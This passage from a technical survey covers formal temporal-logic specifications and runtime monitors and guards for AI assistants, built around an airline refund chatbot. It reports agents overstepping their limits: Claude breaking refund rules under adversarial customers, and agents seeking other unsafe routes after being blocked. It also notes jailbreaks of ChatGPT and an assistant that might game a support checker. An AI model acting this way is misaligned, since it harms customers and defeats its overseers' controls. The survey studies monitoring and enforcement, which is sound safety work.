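| Find the propositions in a sentence | 144 | 65 | 80 | not tested |
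| Tell well-formed formulas from malformed ones | 299 | 59 | 68 | not tested |
| Translate a sentence into LTL with future operators | 447 | 32 | 32 | 46 |
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 306 | 61 | 66 | 75 |
| Write traces that satisfy or violate a formula | 306 | 59 | 66 | 69 |
| Translate a sentence into LTL with past operators | 294 | 44 | 45 | 53 |

To mark a translation, they used NuSMV, a model checker, which tests whether a formula is true of every trace of a system. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if φ → ψ and ψ → φ are both true of every possible trace. Suppose the reference formula is `¬say(b) W sup(b)` and the translation is `¬say(b) U sup(b)`. The translation implies the reference, but the reference doesn't imply the translation, so the translation is too strong. This method accepts any correct formula, however it is written.

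The paper's average translation score is 24% in the text, but the averages in its appendix run from 32% to 46%. Part of the discrepancy may come from formulas that NuSMV couldn't compare with the reference because they were malformed or used different propositions. Danso and colleagues say they excluded these formulas, but Claude Sonnet's reported score makes sense only if most of them were counted as wrong. The next table gives recalculated scores for the best run of each of four models on future-time sentences, using only the formulas that NuSMV could compare.

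| Model | Equivalent | Not equivalent | Could not compare | Reported score | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 269 | 145 | 456 | 33% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 261 | 157 | 10 | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 201 | 171 | 8 | 55% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 102 | 228 | 42 | 32% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet is listed with 456 failed comparisons, but the test has only 447 sentences, so there is probably a counting error. Even with the recalculated figures, the best model got about a third of its comparable formulas wrong.

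Danso and colleagues highlight the gain from the Python format, but their averages for each prompt format cover different sets of models. No GPT model received the Python prompt for translation, and two of the three Gemini models received only that prompt. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash received all three prompts: minimal, detailed and Python. With examples in the prompt, Claude's recalculated scores were 43%, 56% and 65%, in that order, and Gemini's were 51%, 47% and 47%. The Python format may help some models a lot and others not at all.

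The main cause of wrong translations was *scope*, meaning how much of the formula an operator covers. The following two formulas differ only in their brackets:

- `G(con(b) → F fix(b))`: after every contradiction, the assistant corrects b.
- `(G con(b)) → F fix(b)`: if every step of the conversation contradicts b, the assistant corrects b at some point.

If we delete the correction from the airline transcript, the first formula becomes false, but the second stays true because only step 3 contradicts b. Both formulas parse and contain the same propositions and operators, so we can only tell them apart by checking what they mean.

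The models were better at classifying traces than at writing formulas, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every trace correctly in one run with the Python format. The prompt for that run included a function that evaluates a formula on a trace, so the model only had to work out what the code would do, and an airline can get that result without a model by running the code.

### When nobody supplies the propositions

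The prompts for the main translation tests gave the propositions, because NuSMV can't meaningfully compare two formulas that use different ones. This is fair for a sentence about traffic lights. But choosing the propositions is the largest and hardest part of translating "do not hallucinate", and a prompt that includes `say(b)` and `sup(b)` gives the model the answer to that part.

Danso and colleagues also ran a smaller test, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56 security requirements, such as when a user must log in again. The model chose its own propositions, and the researchers matched them to the reference by hand before comparing formulas. The score was lower than with supplied propositions when the model revised its answer (40% versus 59%) and when it had no examples (47% versus 53%), but higher when it had examples (44% versus 38%). The scores with supplied propositions came from 19, 17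 and 12 correct formulas out of 32, so a few requirements could have changed the pattern.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated every requirement five times, always choosing its own propositions, and the researchers judged the 450 formulas by hand. On the first try, the models were right in 63% to 83% of cases. With five tries, they produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, though someone still has to identify which formula is correct.

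The most common fault, in 32 formulas, was leaving out part of the requirement. Another 29 had a badly formed proposition, for example one that combined several conditions. A further 23 could be true even when the system broke the requirement. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two restricted conditions. In the example that Newcomb and Ochoa discuss, the model translated this as "if neither condition holds, the override is allowed at the next step". When one of the conditions holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the system allows the override. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct.

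None of these evaluations includes a requirement like "do not overclaim". Their sentences are about locks, logins, spacecraft and phone calls, where the events are mostly clear and the difficult part is their order. Ma and colleagues also excluded any requirement without a temporal constraint, which would probably have ruled out "do not overclaim". Other researchers may have tested such requirements, but an airline can learn little from the scores above about how well a model would translate one.

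Such a test would best start from transcripts that the person responsible for the requirement has already judged. The translator would supply a formula and instructions for the labeller, and the score would be how often the resulting verdicts agree with that person's. Checking whether the formula is equivalent to a single reference formula would work poorly, because two good translations might share no propositions. One might compare a claim with the pages opened so far, and another might compare the confidence of its wording with the probability the model assigns to it.

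### People make the same mistakes

Asking a person to read the model's formula is a limited safeguard, because people who know some LTL can still miss mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* began after two of its authors attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and nobody in the audience noticed it, although they knew some LTL.

In the study, students translating English into LTL got 47% of their answers wrong in each of two rounds. Researchers who had used LTL before got 28% wrong. Translating LTL into English was easier. Students got 23% and 24% wrong, and researchers got 15% wrong. The table adds up the errors in those three rounds, and one answer could contain several errors.

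| Error | Writing LTL | Reading LTL | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out or adding an "always" | 64 | 22 | Writing `say(b) → O sup(b)` without the G |
| Relying on something the formula doesn't state | 42 | 7 | Writing `F fix(b)` and assuming that b then stays corrected |
| Putting a condition at the wrong step | 17 | 24 | Reading `con(b) → fix(b)` as a correction at the next step |
| Taking U for W | 2 | 34 | Reading `¬say(b) U sup(b)` as true if no support ever comes |
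| Thinking that U ends its left side | 0 | 21 | Reading `¬fix(b) U con(b)` as requiring the correction when the contradiction comes |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", which can disable a rule. Without the "always" operator G, `say(b) → O sup(b)` applies only to step 0, where the assistant in the transcript has just opened the fare page. The formula is true there, so a monitor would never report the unsupported claim at step 2.

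The most common error in reading formulas was mistaking U for W. Half of the students in one round made it, as did 9 of 11 in another. A reviewer who made this error would approve `¬say(b) U sup(b)` as a translation of "never state b without a source", because they would read it as `¬say(b) W sup(b)`.

The study itself contains a slip of this kind. It describes `G(Red) U (not Red)`, one of its examples of a wrong answer, as unsatisfiable. A formula with U is true if its right side is true now, so any trace that begins with the red light off satisfies this one. The formula means only that the light is not red now.

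### Five checks before using a formula

A program can do most of the checking, and the person responsible for the requirement only has to judge conversations. Suppose that is the airline's head of refunds. Each new formula should go through five checks:

1. Can any trace satisfy it? A satisfiability checker searches for one. If there is none, every conversation will fail.
2. Can any trace violate it? The same program searches for a trace that satisfies the formula's negation. Somebody who wants the assistant to repeat b later might write `G(say(b) → F say(b))`, which no trace can violate, because F includes the present step.
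3. Can it hold when its trigger occurs? If not, it can be true only of conversations in which the rule never comes into play.
4. Can it hold together with the airline's other rules?
5. Does it sort a set of near-miss transcripts the way the head of refunds does?

The third check looks for *vacuous satisfaction*, where a formula is true only because the situation it covers never arises. In the airline transcript, the rule that every statement about pets needs a source holds vacuously because nobody mentions pets. This is harmless in one conversation, but a formula that can hold *only* vacuously is almost certainly a mistake, since it forbids the situation it should regulate. To test for this, the program adds the condition "the trigger occurs at some step" and searches for a trace that satisfies both the formula and the condition.

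To check whether a single transcript satisfies a formula vacuously, one can replace the part of the formula that states the duty with "false". `G(con(b) → F fix(b))` then becomes `G(con(b) → F false)`, which is true only if no page in the transcript contradicts b. If the transcript satisfies the altered formula, it satisfied the original vacuously.

Vacuous passes can also make results look better than they are. If 10 of 10,000 conversations violate a rule, 99.9% pass. But if only 50 of the 10,000 involved the trigger, the assistant broke the rule in one out of five relevant conversations.

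They can also hide conflicts between rules. Andresel and colleagues tested their system on "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The first two are both true if nobody ever makes a request, so the set becomes unsatisfiable only when the third is added. Whoever runs the fourth check should therefore add situations in which the rules apply.

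When a set is unsatisfiable, the checker can also return a small group of formulas that can't all be true. In one variation, the second sentence read "no request shall be granted", and the model translated it as `G ¬request`, "nobody ever makes a request". This formula conflicted with `F request`, which exposed the mistranslation. In another variation, the model translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". The conflict disappeared because only one formula had to be true. An ordinary program should join the formulas to avoid this error.

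### The checks on a faulty refund rule

Suppose the rule is "never state a refund rule before checking it", and a model translates it for claim b as

`G(¬say(b) U open(r))`

Here `open(r)` means that the assistant opens the refund page. This translation is invented, but its mistakes are realistic, because Req2LTL adds "globally" by default when a sentence doesn't specify a scope, many people confuse U with W, and `open(r)` is an obvious way to translate "checking".

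The formula passes the first two checks. A one-step conversation in which the assistant opens the refund page satisfies it, and one that consists only of a greeting violates it. The second example should already worry the head of refunds, since a greeting breaks no refund rule. It helps to read the examples the checker returns as well as its yes-or-no answers.

For the third check, the trigger is a statement of b, so the program adds `F say(b)`. The check also needs the fact that each step is either a sentence or a tool call, so `say(b)` and `open(r)` are never true together. The checker finds no trace that satisfies all these conditions, because with G in front, the formula requires the page to open at the same step as the statement. The formula therefore forbids the assistant from stating b at all, even after opening the page.

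Removing the G gives `¬say(b) U open(r)`, which passes the third check, because the assistant can open the page and then state b. For the fourth check, suppose the airline already has a rule that the assistant may open the refund page only after the customer has asked about refunds:

`¬open(r) W ask(q)`

The program adds the situation in which the customer never asks, `G ¬ask(q)`. The existing rule then forbids the assistant to open the page, while the formula with U requires it. Any two of the three formulas can be true together, so the check doesn't show which one is wrong. The head of refunds can see that it is the one with U, because nobody wants the assistant to open the refund page for a customer who asks only about seats. Replacing U with W removes the conflict.

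The formula is now `¬say(b) W open(r)`. For the fifth check, the airline writes five short conversations that differ in only a detail or two:

| Conversation | Head of refunds | `G(¬say(b) U open(r))` | `¬say(b) U open(r)` | `¬say(b) W open(r)` | `¬say(b) W sup(b)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the refund page, which supports b, then states b | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| States b, then opens the refund page, which contradicts b | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
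| Answers a question about seats and opens no page | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Opens the refund page, which contradicts b, then states b | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Opens the fare conditions, which support b, then states b | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The formula with W and `open(r)` gives different verdicts from the head of refunds on the last two conversations. It passes an assistant that looks up the rule and then states the opposite, and it fails one that found the rule on another page. Both errors come from using `open(r)`, because what matters is that a page supports b. Replacing `open(r)` with `sup(b)` makes the formula match all five judgements, and gives the support rule the airline had already written by hand. The logical checks could not have found this fault, since `¬say(b) W open(r)` is a sensible rule for a different requirement.

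Five conversations can't show that a formula is right in every case. If two candidate formulas, φ and ψ, remain, a program can search for a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and somebody can turn it into a conversation for the head of refunds to judge. Andresel and colleagues describe an earlier tool, LLMon, that uses such distinguishing traces to help people choose between readings. For `open(r)` and `sup(b)`, the search could have produced the fourth conversation in the table without anyone having to think of it.

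The people who judge conversations will disagree about some of them. Suppose the assistant writes "I think customers can claim refunds after the flight, but let me check" and then opens the refund page. The head of refunds may accept this because the customer knows that the answer is provisional, while a colleague may object that the customer could stop reading after that sentence. Both can use the formula `¬say(b) W sup(b)`, but they disagree about whether the sentence counts as stating b. The airline has to settle that in the labeller's instructions.

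## Running the specification on logs and live systems

An airline can use a finished formula in three ways. An *audit* applies it to the logs of past conversations. A *monitor* applies it to a conversation as it happens. A *guard* also steps in before the assistant breaks the rule. Monitors and guards run before the conversation has ended, so they need a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated".

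### Three verdicts

Alamdari and colleagues use a three-valued version of LTL that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced in 2006. After each step, the verdict on a formula is

- *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy the formula,
- *violated* if every possible continuation would violate it,
- *undecided* in all other cases.

The continuations are infinite, as in standard LTL. On the airline transcript, five of the earlier formulas get these verdicts:

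| Formula | Steps 0 and 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `¬say(a) W sup(a)` | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| `¬say(b) W sup(b)` | Undecided | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| `F fix(b)` | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Satisfied |
| `G(con(b) → X fix(b))` | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Violated | Violated |
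| `G(con(b) → F fix(b))` | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final because they hold however the conversation continues. Some formulas can reach only one of these verdicts. While the conversation continues, `G ¬say(b)` cannot be judged satisfied, because the assistant could still state b, and `F fix(b)` cannot be judged violated, because the correction could still come.

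The formula in the last row, `G(con(b) → F fix(b))`, can reach neither verdict. At any point in the conversation, the assistant could still satisfy it by correcting b and never again opening a page that contradicts b, or violate it by opening such a page and never correcting b afterwards. Computer scientists call a formula *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. This formula is therefore not monitorable, although it is the most natural way to write "the assistant corrects its mistakes".

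### Rewriting the formula after each step

Nobody can go through infinitely many continuations. Alamdari and colleagues use *progression* instead, which rewrites a formula after each step into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The rules are short:

| Formula | What remains after the step |
|---|---|
| An atomic proposition p | "True" if p holds at this step, otherwise "false" |
| ¬φ | The negation of what remains of φ |
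| φ ∧ ψ or φ ∨ ψ | What remains of φ and of ψ, joined the same way |
| X φ | φ |
| G φ | What remains of φ, and also G φ |
| F φ | What remains of φ, or else F φ |
| φ U ψ | What remains of ψ, or else what remains of φ together with φ U ψ |

Weak until follows the same pattern as U. The verdict is "satisfied" if the remaining formula is "true" and "violated" if it is "false".

Let R stand for `G(con(b) → F fix(b))`. No page contradicts b at steps 0, 1 and 2 of the transcript, so the implication is true at each of these steps, and the formula left to check is still R.

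At step 3 the assistant opens the refund page and `con(b)` becomes true. The implication now requires `F fix(b)`. The assistant doesn't correct b at this step, so `F fix(b)` carries over, and what remains is

`F fix(b) ∧ R`

Step 4, about seats, changes nothing. At step 5 the assistant corrects b, `F fix(b)` becomes "true" and drops out, and R remains.

The verdict is "undecided" after each of the six steps, but the remaining formula is more informative. After steps 3 and 4 it contains an unmet obligation to correct b, which is gone after step 5. An airline could show its staff a list of unmet obligations for every open conversation.

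The remaining formulas also determine the verdict when the customer closes the window. If a formula contains no X, a program can replace every remaining G or W formula with "true" and every remaining F or U formula with "false", since nothing more will happen. After step 5 only R remains, so the transcript satisfies the rule. If the customer had left after step 4, `F fix(b)` would have become false and the transcript would have violated the rule.

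A deadline lets the monitor report the failure earlier. With `G(con(b) → F[0,2] fix(b))`, the remaining formula after step 3 requires a correction within the next two steps, and after step 4 it requires one at the next step. If step 5 had been another answer about seats, the remaining formula would have become "false" at that step.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Alamdari and colleagues' program, TRAC, passes each new input and output to the labeller, progresses the formula with the resulting labels and reports the verdict. It also saves every step that changed the formula, as evidence for the verdict. For R, it would save steps 3 and 5, the two a reviewer would want to read.

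Engineers more often compile a formula into an automaton, a fixed network of states that the monitor moves through, but Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because the rule stays readable and the airline can add or drop a rule without rebuilding anything.

The theorem assumes a *perfect labeller*, which assigns every relevant proposition and no wrong ones. With such a labeller, if TRAC reports that a formula is "violated" or "satisfied", no continuation can make that verdict wrong.

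The theorem does not guarantee that TRAC reports every violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable. Suppose one rule requires the assistant to state b at some point, and another forbids it to state b after opening a page that contradicts b. If the assistant opens such a page before stating b, the remaining formula includes both `F say(b)` and `G ¬say(b)`. No continuation can satisfy both, so the correct verdict is "violated", but the rewriting rules never reduce this pair to "false" as long as the assistant stays silent about b. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. An airline could catch them by running a satisfiability checker on the remaining formula from time to time.

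Because a violation is final, TRAC can't count how often an assistant breaks a rule. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a version that resets to the original formula after every final verdict, including "satisfied". This version would give a false alarm on the airline transcript. At step 0 the fare page satisfies `¬say(a) W sup(a)`, so the program resets and keeps no record of the page. At step 1 the assistant states a, and the program reports a violation because no page has supported a since the reset. To avoid this, the airline can have the labeller set `src(a)` to true whenever some page opened so far supports a, and check `G(say(a) → src(a))` instead. That formula is never finally satisfied, so the program resets only after real violations.

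### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to give a language model the log and the rules in English and ask it to list the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with progression in the three game-like worlds where they also measured labelling accuracy. Agents based on several language models received a task and a set of rules and broke some of the rules.

| World | Task | Rules | Example of a rule |
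|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1 |
| Cooking | Prepare a meal | 4 | After taking an item, examine it in the next step |
| Science laboratory | Use a thermometer | 5 | Measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box |

Some judges received only the log and the rules. Others also received examples of compliance and violation, and a third group received the examples plus a perfect list of the true propositions at each step. In the competing method, the model only labelled single propositions, and progression used those labels to check the rules. The researchers scored each method by F1 over 40 runs. They plotted the scores without printing the values, but progression clearly scored highest in all three worlds. Even with a small model as the labeller, it matched or beat the largest judge models.

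The perfect labels did not reliably help the judges, so the judges mainly had trouble with the order of events rather than with recognising them. This is the paper's best evidence for using the logic to check that order.

The comparison favours progression in one respect, because the correct answers came from the same monitor, running with hand-coded labellers. A judge that follows an English rule therefore loses points wherever the rule differs slightly from its formula.

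A second set of experiments avoids most of this problem by using very simple rules. Each step of an artificial log named an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, and the model had to decide whether the log satisfied a rule such as "A happens, and later B happens". Half of the logs did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated A from B, and with longer gaps their accuracy fell almost to chance. The best models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps. But when the rule branched into 16 possible sequences of events, they also got worse as the gap grew, and again as the number of rules or of propositions per step increased. Rewriting the rules in more precise English, or adding the LTL formula to the prompt, did not reliably help.

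Newer models would probably do better, and a strong model may judge a six-step conversation about refunds well enough. Progression matters more for long logs with hundreds of claims and many rules.

All of these propositions were clear-cut, such as whether a package is on the truck or whether a shape is a red oval. One of the paper's example business rules is that the assistant should always *warmly* greet the customer, but no experiment included anything like "warmly", or a proposition like `sup(b)`, on which human judges often disagree. The results therefore show that a program should handle the order of events once the labels are right. They don't show how well the method works for hallucination, where most of the errors would come from the labels.

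### Checking what the assistant says

Zhang and colleagues tested their system RvLLM on language closer to an airline's. Their Singapore railway test has 304 short stories, 280 of which contain a violation. A researcher spent three days turning 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. The rules helped Gemini 2.0 Flash most, raising the share of violations it caught from 37.0% to 87.2%. The same model judged the stories and supplied the labels, so the gain didn't come from adding a stronger model.

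Part of the gain was inevitable, because the combined system reports a violation if either the model or the rules find one. It therefore catches at least as many violations as the model alone, and raises at least as many false alarms. Gemini cleared every harmless story on its own, but only 82.6% with the rules. With just 24 harmless stories, that is about four false alarms, which is weak evidence of how many an airline would get.

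RvLLM can also derive new facts and test the model on them. Suppose a model answers that 15.2 is greater than 15.12. Under one rule, multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves the order, so the program prompts the model to answer whether 152 is greater than 151.2. If the model answers no, it has contradicted itself. An airline could test claim b the same way by asking the assistant whether somebody who flew yesterday can still claim a refund. A contradiction shows that one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. Of the ten contradictions the program found for Qwen 2.5 14B, seven concerned questions the model had first answered correctly.

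A third test separates errors missed because no rule covers them from errors missed because of poor labelling. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for three common mistakes in solving inequalities and applied them to 40 exam questions. Qwen 2.5 7B got 23 of the questions wrong. In 15 of those, its solution broke one of the three rules. The other eight contained mistakes that no rule covered, so more rules would have helped there. With the same rules, the program found 12 of the 15 when DeepSeek-V3 was the labeller, but only five when Qwen 2.5 32B was. Only better labelling could help it find the rest of the 15.

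### When an earlier claim falls

The correction rule does not require the assistant to withdraw advice it based on a false claim, and neither progression nor RvLLM fixes this. Suppose that after step 2 the assistant had added, "So you can safely buy the cheaper ticket and claim the money back later." When it corrects b at step 5, `fix(b)` becomes true and the obligation to correct b is met. But the assistant has not withdrawn its advice to buy the cheaper ticket, which could still cost the customer money.

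The verifier in *Grounded Continuation* can find such consequences. It maps what each claim in a conversation depends on. A language model assigns each utterance to one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting, undermining and revising, and an ordinary program then updates the map and the status of each claim. When the assistant withdraws b, the program follows the links backwards and lists the advice about the ticket as depending on b.

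The researchers tested whether the map helps models answer questions. In one test, models read a long series of facts, 35–40% of which were later replaced, and had to give the current ones. Five models answered 46–95% of the simple questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, which finds passages similar to the question, and 94–98% with the map. On questions that required combining several facts, accuracy rose from 4–13% to 64–74%.

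The benchmark supplied the updates for those results in structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract them from the raw text, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points for the three models and two shorter series tested. But these texts are lists of numbered facts, and an airline should expect the smaller gain seen on long open-ended conversations. There, the map scored 0.249 against 0.202 for retrieval when an earlier premise had changed, and 0.347 against 0.353 when none had.

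As with TRAC, the proofs apply to the map as recorded. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, found exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. Its rate was 30% on the four turns where the standing of claims changed most. If the model misses the link between the refund claim and the advice, the program will leave the advice standing.

The map also doesn't check where a claim came from. It compares a reply with what the participants have already said, so once the assistant has invented b, later statements can rely on b until somebody withdraws it. The airline would still need `¬say(b) W sup(b)` to detect the invention.

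### Stepping in before the violation

A customer who has already acted on a false claim gains little from a report about it. Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC so that it can act early. At each step the program lets the model continue for three more steps, several times over, and counts how often a continuation breaks a rule. If the share is too high, the program intervenes in one of three ways:

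- It generates five candidate outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the remaining formula, in English, to the model's prompt.
- It hands the next action to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

For every combination of model and world, at least one of the three methods lowered the violation rate, and the agents did about as well on their tasks as before. No method worked best everywhere, so an airline would have to try all three.

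Prediction also requires the rules to have deadlines. No sequence of three more steps can violate an unbounded `F fix(b)`, so the program would never predict a violation of that rule. If the rule set a limit of two steps, the program could remind the assistant at step 4 that it still has to correct what it said about refunds.

Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' system for enforcing rules on the order of tool calls, makes forbidden calls impossible. Before a call goes out, a solver checks whether the trace, with the call added, could still satisfy the rules. In terms of the three verdicts, the system blocks a call only if it would make the verdict "violated". It then backs up and regenerates part of the call if the model is open, but if the company can reach the model only through a provider, it rejects the whole call and asks the model for another. A special event marks the end of the trace,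 so the agent can't finish normally while a duty is outstanding.

They tested it on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which another model simulates the customer. The table shows how often agents followed all the rules, and how often they both followed the rules and completed the task.

| Agent and setting | Kept the rules, without Agent-C | Kept the rules, with it | Safe and complete, without it | Safe and complete, with it |
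|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The weakest agent gained the most from the guard. Without it, the two strong agents broke the airline's rules in almost a third of tasks, but preventing those violations added only a few completed tasks.

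The guard made a bigger difference against dishonest customers. In one τ-bench script, the customer insists on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue that refund, although its instructions forbade it. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 attacks for each setting. Without the guard, Claude carried out the harmful request in five of the 17 attacks on the shop. With the guard, no agent carried out any of the harmful requests. The guard increased Qwen3-32B's average time on an ordinary task from 333 seconds to about 480.

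A perfect record is possible here because the labels come from recorded facts. The log shows whether a tool call happened, and the shop's database shows which card paid for an order. The guarantee is weaker when a rule depends on what somebody said, such as a rule that requires the customer's explicit approval before the agent acts. Kamath and colleagues gave the agents an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record this approval in the trace. Agent-C can guarantee that the agent calls this tool before acting, but not that the customer approved.

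### What blocking costs

Agent-C's results suggest that blocking unsafe actions has almost no downside. Dantas and colleagues cite another τ-bench study in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but under 5% of tasks were both safe and correct in most settings. They call this the *verifier tax*.

The two percentages can both be correct because one counts actions and the other counts tasks. Suppose an agent tries ten unsafe actions during a task, and the guard has an independent 94% chance of stopping each one. At least one unsafe action gets through in 46% of such tasks. In the other 54%, the agent has done nothing unsafe, but it may not have finished the task. Agents could plausibly make many attempts per task, since those in the study looked for other unsafe routes after being blocked.

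Dantas and colleagues consider this the most important empirical finding in the literature they reviewed, but it rests on that single study, which they rate as having a moderate risk of bias. They give most of the field's main claims the lowest certainty grade, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, in which a language model reads the company's policy in English and rejects calls that seem to break it. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B kept the rules in 77.1% of the shop tasks, up from 37.7% without it. But the share of tasks it completed without breaking the rules fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. So a guard can make an agent follow the rules more often but complete fewer tasks within them.

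Agent-C avoided this on the same tasks. Regenerating part of a call explains only some of the difference. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the version of Agent-C that rejects a call and asks again still completed 36.5% of the shop tasks safely, compared with 42.1% for the full version and 11.3% for the agent without a guard. A more likely explanation is that Agent-C's rules are exact, so it never lets a forbidden call through or rejects a permitted one, provided the rules match what the company means. But stricter enforcement doesn't always lead to more tasks being completed safely. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, a rival system called AgentSpec let the agent break rules in about a fifth of tasks, yet 38.7% of tasks ended safe and complete, compared with 35.8% for Agent-C.

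A guard therefore suits the airline's assistant best for actions such as issuing refunds and selling tickets, where the log and the database supply the labels. A guard on sentences would have to hold back each sentence until a support checker had processed it, because the assistant can't take it back once the customer has seen it. It would also resemble DynaGuard more than Agent-C, since a fallible model would decide what to block, and every false alarm would block a sound answer. When the checker finds no support, the airline would do better to make the assistant open the relevant page and try again. In the transcript, that would have moved step 3 ahead of step 2, so the assistant would have seen the refund rule before saying anything about refunds.

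## Arguments over how much of safety can be specified

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for powerful AI systems in general, not just for actions such as refund payments. Others doubt that anyone can write down what such a guarantee should cover, and a few claim to have proved that it is impossible.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers can always miss something. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

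Their alternative has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

("Safety" has its everyday meaning here, not the technical one from Alpern and Schneider.)

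The formulas for the airline assistant have no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It can check `¬say(b) W sup(b)`, but not "No customer loses money because of a false refund claim", which also depends on what customers do after reading the claim.

The paper grades specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column applies the grades to the airline.

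| Level | Specification | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | People judge by intuition | Staff mark bad conversations |
| 2 | Plain language that an AI system interprets | A language model looks for "hallucinations" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Refunds go only to the card that paid |
| 4 | Logic, with neural networks recognising some of the concepts | `¬say(b) W sup(b)`, with a model as labeller |
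| 5 | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Refund rules that a model formalises and staff approve piece by piece |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of misleading a customer |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | None |

Most of the airline's formulas are at Level 4. In practice, a Level 3 rule can be more dependable, because database records about cards contain fewer errors than a labeller's judgments about support.

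Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard the upper levels are. One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. The specifier could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a chatbot's beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, so people will disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well until a system starts to optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, an assistant trained to satisfy `sup(b)` could learn to pick pages that fool the support checker.

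Proponents of formal specification argue that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. They add that engineers can sometimes avoid specifying the hardest concepts. For example, engineers can define safety for a whole self-driving car even if they can't define what it means for its camera software to recognise objects correctly. Similarly, an airline can specify which refunds its system pays without specifying every sentence the system writes about refunds.

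Some of the paper's own examples are still as vague as "do not hallucinate". The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and a medical system must "precisely diagnose diseases".

### What researchers have built since

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded much of the work. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, had already conceded that formally verifying fully general AI might be impossible. He proposed using such AI to write specifications for particular problems and then produce solutions that a program can certify.

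ARIA's programme on this idea, Safeguarded AI, has run since mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan included training specialised AI models for the work. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped that part because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

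In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million set aside for specialised models into tools for modelling and proof. It starts with cybersecurity, where formally verified software in an earlier American military research programme withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The planned specifications include claims in probabilistic temporal logic, such as a limit on how much a system may raise the probability of a bad outcome compared with doing nothing.

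So far this is mostly a plan for tools that have yet to be demonstrated. It lists about 40 possible applications, from compilers to water treatment, but no chatbots. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions, and will need better ways to audit them. The airline had a small version of this problem when its head of refunds had to judge whether a well-formed formula expressed the right rule.

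### Does harm escape every specification?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that a complete specification of harm is impossible, however good the tools. The argument has three premises:

- There is a true classification, O, of states into harmful and not harmful.
- O is external to the specification, whose information content is called I.
- A system can't contain perfect information about something external to itself.

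The argument then compares two quantities. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a state is harmful. The mutual information I(O;I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is

I(O;I) < H(O)

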